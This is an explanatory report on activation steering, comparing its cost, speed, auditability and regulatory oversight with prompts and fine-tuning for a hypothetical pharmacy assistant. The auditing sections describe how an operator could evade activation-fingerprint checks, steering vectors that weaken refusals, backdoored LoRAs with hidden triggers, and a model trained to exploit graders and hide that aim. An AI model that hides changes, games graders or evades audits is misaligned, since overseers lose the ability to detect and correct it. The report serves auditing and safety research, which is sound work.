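The numerator is the number of additions needed to add the vector, one for each of the H numbers in the activation. The denominator is the computation the model ordinarily does for one token. L is the number of layers, and 4H² covers the four weight matrices in a layer's attention. The last term covers attending to the C tokens in the context, with keys of size d_k and values of size d_v. For H = 4,096, L = 32, C = 4,096 and d_k = d_v = 64, the result is 4,096 divided by 2.17 billion, or about 0.00019%.

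The denominator omits the multilayer perceptrons, although Wu notes that they account for most of a model's computation. It also counts a single attention head of size 64, while Llama 2 7B has 32 heads of size 128. Both omissions understate the model's ordinary computation, so the true percentage is lower. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller count for Llama 2 7B of 0.000032%, about a sixth of Wu's figure. Including the multilayer perceptrons triples the ordinary computation, and counting multiplications and additions separately doubles it again.

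The head count matters more for the memory a prompt uses. Wu's formula would give about 4 MB for the 500-token prompt, which is too low by a factor of 64. Wu's figures for a prompt's computation are also inconsistent. For a 50-token prompt in a 16,384-token context, the text gives 0.0001%, the table gives 0.008%, and the formula gives 0.014%.

Wu's main conclusion holds despite these errors. A prompt accounts for a smaller share of the computation as conversations grow, so efficiency alone is a weak reason to prefer steering. Bao and colleagues calculated that a 100-token steering prompt accounts for 84% of the computation needed to process the input when the user's message has 20 tokens, but 0.77% when it has 16,000. They assumed the model processes the prompt again for every request, which shared caching avoids. The model must still attend to the cached prompt as it generates text, and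 by their formula, 500 tokens of instructions add about 2% to the computation for each new token in a short conversation.

Bao and colleagues also propose adding the vector only to a few tokens of the user's prompt, which requires no extra computation while the model generates its answer. In their example, this reduces the computation for steering by a factor of 37. They call the difference huge in relative terms, but steering originally added less than a millionth to the model's computation.

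### Measured speed

Counting operations leaves out the time a GPU spends moving numbers through memory and starting each operation. It also leaves out the effect of steering on the inference engine, the software that runs a model for many users at once. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, added steering to vLLM, an open-source engine, and measured the speed of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They used vectors of zeros so that steering wouldn't change the length of the answers. The table shows how much throughput, in tokens per second, fell compared with plain vLLM. Short answers had up to 128 tokens and long ones up to 2,048.

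| Steering | Many requests, short answers | Many requests, long answers | One request, short answer | One request, long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10% | 4% | 11% | 14% |
| All 28 layers | 12% | 6% | 21% | 16% |
| Three vectors on all layers | 19% | 9% | 34% | 23% |

Based on the arithmetic alone, steering one layer should cause a loss of about 0.0001%. Steering all 28 layers takes 28 times as many additions as steering one, yet with many requests the loss was only about two percentage points larger. Most of the loss must therefore come from running the steering code at all.

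Steering is hard to add to inference engines partly because of the way they gain speed. vLLM normally records a sequence of GPU operations once and replays it with a single call, a technique called a CUDA graph. An ordinary hook works only with this turned off. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a plug-in IBM released in November 2026, avoids the problem by building the steering into the recorded graph. Ko, Fang and colleagues describe the remaining slowdown as small but give no figure. They also note that vLLM still has no built-in support for changing activations, so an operator who wants to steer has to install and maintain an add-on.

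Steering with a research library can be much slower than steering with a vLLM add-on. With all layers steered and long answers, Xu and colleagues measured 7,074 tokens per second with their add-on, compared with 653 and 317 with two libraries built on Hugging Face Transformers, a general-purpose toolkit. Most of that gap comes from the difference in speed between vLLM and Transformers. *vLLM-Lens*, another vLLM add-on, was about eight times as fast as Transformers at recording activations, though about 20% slower than vLLM without recording. If the pharmacy moved its assistant from vLLM to a research library to steer it, it might need about ten times as many GPUs.

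The relative slowdown may be smaller on larger models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports no measurable slowdown on Llama 3.3 70B. The four conditions differed in speed by about 1%, and one steered version was faster than the original. That test ran one conversation at a time, so it doesn't predict the speed of a busy server. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with autoencoder features, found a 1% slowdown of 8 milliseconds, less than the variation between runs. The autoencoder added half a gigabyte of memory, far more than a plain vector would.

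More elaborate steering methods run more slowly. HyperSteer, one of the methods that beat prompting on AxBench, uses a second network. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) found that this network added an overhead of 3.54 times while Gemma 2 2B reads its input, but none while it generates output. The paper's own method, FLAS, slows down every token, with an expected overhead of 25% to 30% on the same model even after optimization. The speed of a fixed vector is therefore a poor guide to the speed of the methods with the best scores.

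### Serving many versions at once

LoRA made it unnecessary several years ago to run a separate copy of the model for each fine-tune, although advocates of steering sometimes still compare it with that setup. *S-LoRA* (2023) served 2,000 adapters on top of one shared model. Throughput fell slightly as the number of adapters rose to around 100, then leveled off. *LoRA Land* (2024) served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B to thousands of users from one GPU.

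Small vectors still have an advantage when many versions of a model run together. At each step, the engine reads the model's weights from memory once and produces the next token for every active request. If the requests use different adapters, the engine has to read those too. In *Scute*, Walker and Baraniuk (2026) calculated this extra reading for Llama 3.1 8B, the pharmacy's model, with 16 adapters in use. Rank-16 LoRAs add 1.34 GB per step, which takes about 2 milliseconds on their GPU. (IA)³ adapters, which multiply activations by learned vectors, add about 0.01 GB and take about 0.01 milliseconds. The model without adapters took 27 to 31 milliseconds per token under load, so 16 different LoRAs would slow it by roughly 7%.

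They also served 1,024 adapters from one 48 GB GPU, half of them (IA)³ and half VeRA, another compact type. Their system handled 6 requests per second within its time limits, compared with 4 when they converted the same adapters to LoRAs. But the converted LoRAs had rank 64, making each eight times the size of a rank-8 LoRA, so an operator who trained small LoRAs from the start would probably lose less speed. They did not test steering vectors. Their general formula allows for adding a vector to a layer's output, but their software doesn't implement this.

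Both *vLLM-Lens* and the IBM plug-in can also apply different steering vectors to different requests in the same batch. This would suit a company with hundreds of business customers who each want a different tone. The pharmacy has one assistant and needs one change, so it can merge a single LoRA into the weights and the model will run exactly as fast as before.

### The price of a small fine-tune

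Computing a steering vector takes minutes. Bao and colleagues needed about 1.5 minutes to train one on Gemma 2 2B, or up to 8 minutes with a training objective that compares pairs of answers. Feng and colleagues took about 15 minutes to find which individual activations to steer.

A small fine-tune is cheap too. Thinking Machines charges $0.44 per million tokens to train a LoRA on Qwen3-8B. It retired the pharmacy's model, Llama 3.1 8B, in June 2026, so this estimate uses Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size. Training on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, three times over, would use 1.5 million tokens and cost $0.66. Making a difference-in-means vector from 256 messages of 100 tokens each would cost about half a cent at the same company's price for reading input. Computing the vector takes roughly 400 trillion operations, far below the compute thresholds in AI laws.

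Larger hosted models cost more. OpenAI charges $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, so the same job would cost $37.50 for a customer who still has access to fine-tuning. The tuned model also costs 50% more to use than the original, at $3 instead of $2 per million input tokens and $12 instead of $8 per million output tokens. On a busy service, that surcharge would soon exceed the price of the training.

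Examples are the expensive part of fine-tuning. If a pharmacist spends three minutes writing or correcting each answer, 1,000 answers take 50 hours. A difference-in-means vector can use replies the assistant has already given, and the pharmacist time this saves is worth much more than the 65 cents of computation.

### Searching for settings and testing

Steering loses much of this computational advantage when engineers search for a good layer and strength. According to Bao and colleagues, choosing the strength for each vector requires generating and grading hundreds of answers.

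Suppose the pharmacy's engineers try 14 strengths, as many as in AxBench, at each of 10 layers and test every combination on 200 messages. That produces 28,000 answers. If each answer is 300 tokens long, generating them all costs about $5 at Thinking Machines' price of $0.60 per million tokens. A second model has to grade the answers. GPT-5.6 Terra would do this for about $40 if it reads 600 tokens and writes 20 for each answer, at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. The search costs about $45 in total, around 9,000 times as much as the vector.

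The table compares this with a prompt and a LoRA at the same prices. The figures are based on engineers trying 10 wordings of the prompt and training the LoRA with four different settings. They include the cost of running Goyal and Daumé III's 2,500 jailbreak prompts once on the original model and once on the changed one. They leave out staff time and the small cost of reading the test messages.

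| Step | Prompt | Steering vector | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the change | – | $0.005 | $2.64 |
| Comparing settings | $3.24 | $45.36 | $1.30 |
| Jailbreak test | $8.10 | $8.10 | $8.10 |
| Total | $11.34 | $53.47 | $12.04 |

On these assumptions, steering costs more than four times as much as LoRA, even though the vector itself costs almost nothing. The engineers can narrow the gap by comparing the 10 layers at one strength and then the 14 strengths at the best layer. This takes only 4,800 answers, which cost about $8, but it might miss the best combination. Instead of generating whole answers, they could measure how likely the model is to begin with a refusal. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) proposes predicting, before the model finishes its answer, whether a given strength will succeed, which would also shorten the search.

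Bao and colleagues avoid the search by training the strength together with the vector. But their method has more training settings, and they estimate that choosing them could take up to 768 additional runs for a given layer of a model. They calculate that the method is worthwhile only for an operator who makes more than about 55 vectors, and the pharmacy needs one.

All of these sums are small for a company, and an engineer's day costs more than any of them. Staff time also makes testing expensive, because someone has to collect the test messages, decide which ones the assistant should refuse, and check a sample of the grades. That work is much the same for all three methods, and a full set of side-effect tests needs far more than jailbreak messages. The pharmacy has to pay for testing again whenever it changes the model or the system prompt. With steering, a new model also requires a new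 search for the layer and strength.

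## What an auditor can see of each kind of change

An auditor can detect fine-tuning from a checksum of the stored weights and prompting from a prompt log, but neither reveals a steering vector added while the model runs. The auditor can still look for one by inspecting the server or by comparing the assistant's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Finding out what the vector does is harder. New tools can often identify the concept it represents, but that doesn't reveal its side effects, and a model's own report of being steered is poor evidence.

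### Four questions for each change

Suppose a regulator notices that the pharmacy's assistant began answering more questions in March and wants to know why. Auditability depends on whether an outsider can detect a change to the system, read what it does, reproduce it, and attribute it to someone. The answers in the table are for an auditor who can inspect the pharmacy's servers and records.

| Question | System prompt | Fine-tuned weights | Steering vector |
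|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Compare entries in the prompt log | Compare checksums of the weights | Inspect the serving code, or compare answers with a trusted copy |
| Read | Read the text | Test the model, or analyze the weight difference | Test the model with the vector on, or use a tool that puts vectors into words |
| Reproduce | Needs the text and the model | Needs the weights file | Needs the vector, the model and every setting |
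| Attribute | Find who edited the prompt | Find who trained or installed the weights | Find who changed the serving code or its settings |

An auditor can easily read a prompt, but its effects can still be surprising, so the auditor has to test a prompted assistant too.

### What checksums and logs reveal

A checksum, or hash, is a short string of characters computed from a file. With a modern hash function, changing even one weight produces a completely different string. If the pharmacy claims to run the original Llama 3.1 8B, an auditor can hash the weights on its server and compare the result with the hash of Meta's published files. A mismatch shows that the files differ but not how, because converting them to another format also changes the hash.

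A steering vector doesn't change the weight files. It might be stored in its own 8 KB file or in the serving code. An unmerged LoRA is also in a separate file, so the auditor has to hash everything the server loads. GPT-6 Astra's edit to Qwen would change the weights' checksum, even though it works by steering. Whether the checksum changes depends on where the operator stores a change, regardless of what the change does.

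A prompt log also does not show steering, because steering adds no text to the conversation. The log is useful only if it records the full text that reached the model, including anything the software inserted.

A matching checksum could therefore lead the auditor to conclude that Meta's safety tests of the original model apply to the pharmacy's assistant, even when a vector has weakened the assistant's refusals. Testing the original model with hostile prompts doesn't show how the steered assistant behaves. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate tampering with activations separately from tampering through prompts.

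### What the answers alone can show

Customers and outside researchers usually see only a system's answers, sometimes with token probabilities. This can be enough to detect a change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly records the probabilities for the first token of an answer and tests whether their distribution has shifted. The method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of other methods. It found dozens of unexplained shifts across hundreds of commercial endpoints.

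The same test should detect a vector that affects the first token of the answers to its prompts. It would miss a vector that acts only later in the answer, or only on messages in slang if the test prompts are formal. Researchers in this field have mostly considered other changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines the problem as deciding whether the model's parameters are the same on two dates, so a steered model would count as unchanged. It lists fine-tuning, compression and new system prompts among the possible changes, but not steering.

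Detecting a shift also doesn't identify its cause. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a simple proof. Suppose the pharmacy's model recommends the chain's own painkiller half the time and a rival brand the other half, but the pharmacy would prefer 80% and 20%. Before picking a token, the software can add the logarithm of 0.8/0.5 (about 0.47) to the score of the chain's brand and the logarithm of 0.2/0.5 (about −0.92) to the rival's, which produces exactly that split. A fine-tuned model could produce the same split without adjusting the scores, and an observer who saw only the answers couldn't tell the two systems apart.

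The proof covers adjustments to the model's final scores, and Camargo extends the argument to prompts, steering and other changes without a separate proof. It shows only that two different systems can be indistinguishable, and a real steering vector and a real fine-tune would probably differ on some prompts. The paper is conceptual and offers no evidence that any major provider secretly steers its answers. But it explains why a regulator who finds a bias in the assistant's recommendations still needs access to the servers to find out who or what introduced it.

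### Checking answers against a trusted copy

An auditor who has the model's weights can do better by rerunning the computation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to check whether a provider ran the model it claims to run.

The first, Token-DiFR, relies on how the software picks each token. The software adds random noise to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A seed determines the noise, so an auditor with the same seed, weights and prompt can generate the same noise and should nearly always get the same token.

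Suppose a trusted copy of the pharmacy's model gives "Sorry" a score of 2.0 and "The" a score of 1.5, and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.3. The totals are 2.1 and 1.8, so the reply should start with "Sorry". Steering changes the scores to 1.2 and 1.9. With the same noise, the totals are 1.3 and 2.2, so the assistant's reply starts with "The". The auditor uses the trusted copy's totals to record a discrepancy of 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3, which would have been zero if the tokens had matched. One discrepancy doesn't prove that the model was changed, because different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the auditor averages over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest systems.

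In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. Token-DiFR detected weights compressed to 4 bits per number almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the attention cache at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The smallest changes, including raising the temperature (which controls how random the choice of tokens is) from 1.0 to 1.1, were sometimes undetectable on one model when Karvonen and colleagues accepted several types of GPU as honest.

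Token-DiFR wasn't tested on a steering vector, but it should detect one that turns refusals into answers, on the messages it affects. Such a vector has to change some tokens, and Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the probabilities most at the start of a reply. A vector that acts on only one message in a hundred would be harder to detect, because the other 99 dilute the average. The closest test was a simulated bug that replaced 1% of tokens with a random choice among the likeliest candidates. Token-DiFR detected this easily on Llama 3.1 8B, the pharmacy's model, which suggests that rare changes may be detectable.

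In the second method, Activation-DiFR, the provider saves a compressed fingerprint of each token's activations, and the auditor recomputes the fingerprints from the finished text. The method detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. To reveal steering, the fingerprint must come from a layer after the one where the provider adds the vector, because steering doesn't change the activations in earlier layers for the same text.

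A dishonest provider can generate text one way and compute its fingerprints another way. Karvonen and colleagues note that this would defeat the purpose of compressing the model, since valid fingerprints require the full computation that the provider wanted to avoid. But an operator who steers a model isn't trying to save computation, so this weakness matters more for steering. The operator could generate the answer with the vector on, then run the finished text through the unsteered model and save those fingerprints. This wouldn't work against Token-DiFR, which checks the tokens the system chose.

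Cryptographic proofs would rule out such tricks, but they are far too slow. One system needs about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B, or roughly nine days for a 300-token answer.

Rerunning the model is practical today and can also confirm a declared change. If the pharmacy gives the auditor its vector and settings, the auditor can add the same vector to the trusted copy. The tokens should then match, and a mismatch would mean the pharmacy was running something it hadn't declared.

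### What a steering record must contain

Exact reproduction is difficult even without steering. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times on a large Qwen model with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different answers. Because of rounding, computers get slightly different sums when they add numbers in a different order, and the order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, another inference engine, now offer a deterministic mode that avoids this. It proposes instead to generate tokens at normal speed, check them using a fixed order of addition, and redo any that differ.

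To reproduce a steered answer, the auditor also needs a complete description of the steering. The table shows what the pharmacy's record might contain.

| Entry | Example | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Checksum of the Llama 3.1 8B weights | The vector may act differently in another model |
| Vector | All 4,096 numbers | Rebuilding it from a description may give another vector |
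| Operation | Addition | Removing or capping a direction has different effects |
| Layer | After layer 13 | Later layers process the change |
| Token positions | Every token after the customer's message | The same vector can act once or hundreds of times |
| Strength | −0.5, with the vector at its original length | The push depends on both numbers |
| Condition | Classifier for slang, with its threshold | The vector may be off during a test |
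| Dates and approval | Start, end and responsible employee | Someone has to answer for the change |

The model entry has to identify the exact weights, not just give a name like "Llama". *AuditBench* (2026), which presents a set of models with hidden behaviors for testing auditing methods, computed a separate steering vector for each model because the same pairs of prompts produced different activation differences in each.

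In recent methods, the other entries in the record can contain important details. *VERS* (2026) adds its vector only at the boundaries between paragraphs, so an auditor who added it to every token would be studying a different intervention. *IDEEA* (2026) selects a direction for each input by matching activations to clusters, so its record would have to include every available direction and the rule for choosing among them.

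Steering strength is easy to record incompletely. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), which steers models toward positive or negative states, scales its vector to length 1, then multiplies it by a dose, a fraction chosen separately for each model, and a reference size R. With a dose of 0.5, a fraction of 0.2 and an R of 100, the resulting vector has length 10. An auditor could not work out this length from a log entry of "strength 0.5" alone.

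Camargo proposes a way to make such records hard to falsify. The operator would hash the weights, system prompt, steering settings and sampling settings, then cryptographically sign and timestamp the hashes. The servers would use hardware that can prove which code it loaded, and a tamper-evident log would record every later change. An authorized auditor could then check whether the system had changed between a safety test and its release to customers, without the operator publishing its settings.

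A signature ties a configuration to whoever holds the key, and that may be a company rather than the engineer who made the change. It also doesn't show what the steering does. As Camargo points out, proving that a policy ran doesn't make the policy fair or legal.

### Why a small vector is hard to read

The pharmacy's vector is much smaller than its model, but a person can learn little from reading its 4,096 numbers. Their meaning comes mostly from how they combine, and it depends on how later layers process the activations. A 500-word system prompt takes far more memory but is much easier to inspect.

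An auditor also can't rely on the vector's name, which usually comes from the examples the engineers used or the effect they wanted. Xiong and colleagues' formatting vector would reasonably be called "JSON", but an auditor who approved it by that name would miss that it also made Llama 2 answer more harmful requests. Even an accurate description may hold at only one strength, since Hewitt trained single vectors that produced a different behavior at each of four strengths.

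Auditors use steering vectors too, so uncertainty about which concepts a vector encodes is a problem for their own tools. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) steered models along particular concepts to see whether their decisions changed, and found substantial bias that prompt-only tests often missed. But it leaves the question of what the vectors actually encode to future research.

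### Tools that put directions into words

Two tools from 2026 try to translate the numbers into language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models at Anthropic. In each pair, one model describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild it from the description alone. Both learn from how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

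The descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, but they also contained many false claims. One description correctly identified a text's subject as Korean historical records but included the false claim that the text cited a particular chronicle. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any hypothesis by other means.

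In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write text that strongly activates a given direction. For a vector about apple trees, it should write about orchards. The reward was the cosine similarity between the direction and the activations that the text produced in the original model. An auditor can measure this similarity for any text the trained model writes, whereas a verbal description has no such direct check.

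Both tools were tested on steering vectors for Qwen3.6-27B. A language model was given eight texts from each tool and had to pick the vector's concept from ten candidates, so random guessing would score 10%.

| What the judge saw | Difference-in-means vectors | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Text written to activate the vector | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural language autoencoder's descriptions | 92.8% | 85.7% |
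| Best-matching passages from a 10-million-token collection | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Answers from the model with the vector on | 85.6% | 86.8% |

The differences between the two tools are too small to rank them. For trained vectors, switching the vector on and reading the answers worked about as well as either tool. An auditor with access to the pharmacy's server should therefore try that first, with the vector set to its recorded strength.

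An auditor would learn less in practice than these scores suggest, because an auditor has no list of ten candidates that includes the right one. Judges in the test also had to identify only the concept the vector was built to represent, so a judge who picked "JSON" for Xiong and colleagues' vector would get full marks without noticing the weakened refusals.

Formatting vectors may be especially hard to read. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested their tool on the features of a sparse autoencoder, it failed to activate about 11% of them with eight texts. The tool missed 29% of the features for lists and tables but only 0.1% of those for topics. These results all come from one model and one layer, and an auditor would have to train a new version of the tool for the pharmacy's Llama model.

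### What a weight difference reveals

An auditor who has both the original and the fine-tuned weights can subtract one from the other. For a rank-1 LoRA, the difference in each changed matrix is vsᵀ, which contains both the direction added to the output, v, and its trigger, s. When a hook switches a steering vector on, the trigger is in the hook's code, so an auditor who receives only the vector can't recover it.

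De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested how readable these two vectors are. They trained 48 such LoRAs, each with a hidden trigger. One made the model produce "rage, hate, destroy" after the word "Norway". For the 32 LoRAs triggered by a topic, 85% of the texts generated from the output direction contained one of the hidden words, compared with only 21% for the 16 triggered by a three-digit code.

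The triggers themselves were harder to find. Texts generated from s revealed the right topic 69% of the time and never revealed the right code. These figures assume the auditor knows whether to read each vector forward or backward. When the texts came from both directions, the topic score fell to 35%. A steering record would show which direction to use, because it gives the sign of the strength.

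Most fine-tunes are much more complicated. A rank-8 LoRA on every matrix in the layers of Llama 3.1 8B has about 21 million numbers, and its many directions act together. The auditor can instead run the fine-tuned model and study its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that grade models' answers, and to hide this aim. An AI agent that could only talk to the model and read the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations identified the aim without seeing the training data. Fraser-Taliente's team hadn't reliably managed this with earlier tools.

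The descriptions helped the agent explain the model's strange habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but didn't significantly increase the number it found. The choice of layer also mattered, as the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the aim behind them. Fine-tuned weights are therefore easy to detect and preserve, but interpreting them can take at least as much work as interpreting a vector.

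### Whether the model can report being steered

An auditor could ask the assistant whether someone had steered it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can detect such changes by adding vectors for known concepts to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asking whether they noticed anything. Claude Opus reported the injected concept about one time in five, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, according to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026). On those figures, a yes would be informative, but an auditor could conclude little from a no. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context.

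Open models do worse without special training. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) found that seven of them detected between 0% and 8% of injected vectors. After fine-tuning on examples, the best model detected 95.5% and named the concept 71.2% of the time, with no false alarms. Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the pharmacy's model, reached only 43.3%.

The trained models learned to recognize vectors that resembled those in their training. Gemma 2 9B detected almost none of the vectors made by principal component analysis, and almost none of the difference-in-means vectors at a strength below 1. Training also lowered Gemma's score on GSM8K from 82.8% to 13.0%. The best detector, Qwen 2.5 32B, complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, up from 1%, even without steering. Detecting the steering didn't help the models resist it, and they were easier to steer than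 before training.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) found that a model's answers can understate what its activations contain. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its middle layers carried clear signs of the injection. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. An auditor's results could therefore depend heavily on how they word the question.

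Some apparent detections have a simpler explanation. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and found that injecting a vector made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which fully explained its apparent success at yes-or-no detection. *Introspection or entropy?* applies a similar check and concludes that current open models don't meet its criteria for introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from changes to their input. If so, an assistant might report steering when a customer had typed something odd.

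In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), the philosopher Derek Shiller reviewed a year of this research, repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models, and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. The results were "fairly messy", and other factors accounted for much of the models' apparent ability to introspect. Shiller doesn't rule out introspection, because outsiders can't run these experiments on the most promising models. He argues that researchers with access to those models now have to show that the models really are different.

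An auditor can judge whether the model's report is useful without settling the debate about introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues) offers a useful standard, counting a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. The pharmacy's auditor can search the serving code for a hook with almost no computation, and a model's report is unlikely to be more reliable than that search. The operator also controls the prompt and the activations, so it could steer or instruct the assistant to deny that anyone had changed it.

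## Whether runtime changes escape the oversight of deployed systems

A steering vector would trigger few of the formal checks on AI models. Most of these checks apply when a developer releases a new model or uses a lot of computation to change an existing one. New prompts and small fine-tunes avoid them too. The exceptions are rules that depend on what a change does, such as the EU's rules for high-risk systems and the US rules for medical devices, but the pharmacy's assistant probably falls outside both. There is no public evidence that any large developer uses activation steering in its ordinary service.

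### What triggers each check

A runtime change, such as a new system prompt or a steering vector added through a hook, alters a deployed system's behavior without changing its stored weights. The table shows whether either of these would trigger the main checks.

| Check | Trigger | Would a vector or prompt trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety tests and system card | A new model | No |
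| US voluntary access before release | Planned release of a model with advanced cyber capabilities | Not under the published order |
| EU duties for providers of general-purpose models | A modification that uses over a third of the original training compute | No, in practice |
| EU reassessment of high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | Yes, if it has that effect |
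| US medical-device review | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Yes, if it could have that effect |

According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company tests each new model for harmful answers, dangerous capabilities and bias before release. It publishes the results in a system card, a public report that accompanies each new model family. Between releases, Anthropic can adjust the system prompts of deployed models. It can also add instructions to the system prompt during a conversation if a classifier detects that the user may be trying to write malware. Anthropic calls this "response steering", but it is prompting and uses no steering vector. A large developer therefore makes runtime changes routinely, without a new system card for each one.

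California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, goes a little further by requiring a public report for a new frontier model and for a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification, so adding a steering vector could in principle count. But it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 100 times as many as the pharmacy's model needed.

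### Government access before release

The US government's voluntary framework of 2026 also concentrates on the period before release. The executive order behind it, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows developers to ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", a category based on advanced cyber capabilities. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order does not address changes to models already in service.

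The White House framework for testing AI models might cover runtime changes, but outsiders can't check. The White House finalized it in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for access and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

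De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that any such framework should include a way to detect material changes made after a model's main training. De Mooy is concerned that laws often identify risky models by their training compute, while fine-tuning and other low-compute steps can change what a model does without crossing the threshold. De Mooy doesn't list steering among these steps, but the argument applies even more strongly to it.

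### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarize the training data. Most of these duties fall on the company that developed the model, but another company that modifies it can also become a provider.

Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company or person that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). Because such changes are hard to measure, the guidelines offer an indicative test based on the compute used for the modification. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the current threshold as more than one third of the original model's training compute and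 acknowledges that most fine-tuning will fall below it.

The pharmacy's figures show how far below. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, which is the threshold. The difference-in-means vector estimated earlier took about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, 600 million times too few to reach it. The small LoRA, trained on 1.5 million tokens, would take about 7 × 10¹⁶, which is more than three million times too few. A prompt needs no training. The test therefore misses ordinary fine-tuning as well as steering.

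The Commission based its threshold on computation because more training usually changes a model more. But steering can change a model substantially with very little computation. In Goyal and Daumé III's tests, one vector reduced Llama 3.1 8B's safety score under jailbreaks from 0.55 to 0.25. The guidelines aren't legally binding, their threshold is only indicative, and the Commission assesses each case individually, so a regulator could argue that a vector had significantly changed a model's systemic risk despite the small amount of computation. That argument would be hard to make about an 8-billion-parameter model, since the Act defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models.

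The position is different when a developer steers its own model. Under the guidelines, everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, so a vector would not create a new model or new duties. But if the model has systemic risk, the developer must assess and reduce that risk throughout the lifecycle, including after release. This duty would cover a vector that weakened the model's safeguards, though the regulator might not learn about the vector unless the developer reported it.

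### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The AI Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and to some products covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices. Before a high-risk system enters service, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness, human oversight and other matters. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

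According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a change is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan for it and if it either affects compliance with the requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose. The definition does not mention weights or computation, so a steering vector that made a high-risk system less accurate or less robust could qualify, as could a new prompt.

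In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer has bought a system that ranks job applicants, and its human resources staff adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. The system's risks may shift even though nobody has changed any code or training data. Steering strength is a similar setting, a number that someone can change on a working system.

Schnurr proposes that official guidance list the changes that might count, including fine-tuning, system prompts that unlock new capabilities, replacement guardrails and altered safety thresholds. The proposed list does not name steering vectors, but they could fit under changes to the model or changes to safeguards, depending on what they do. If the Commission listed changes only by technique, an operator could claim that an unlisted technique was exempt, so the Commission should probably add a general entry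 for any change to a model's computation.

An amendment to the Act has postponed these duties for high-risk systems. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the listed high-risk uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that lawmakers wanted time for the supporting technical standards to be ready.

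Even then, the pharmacy's assistant would probably be outside these rules. The listed uses include education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but not repeating the maximum dose printed on a leaflet. The assistant's purpose would matter more than the technique the engineers used. If the chain instead offered it as a tool that recommended doses for individual patients, it might become a medical device and a high-risk system.

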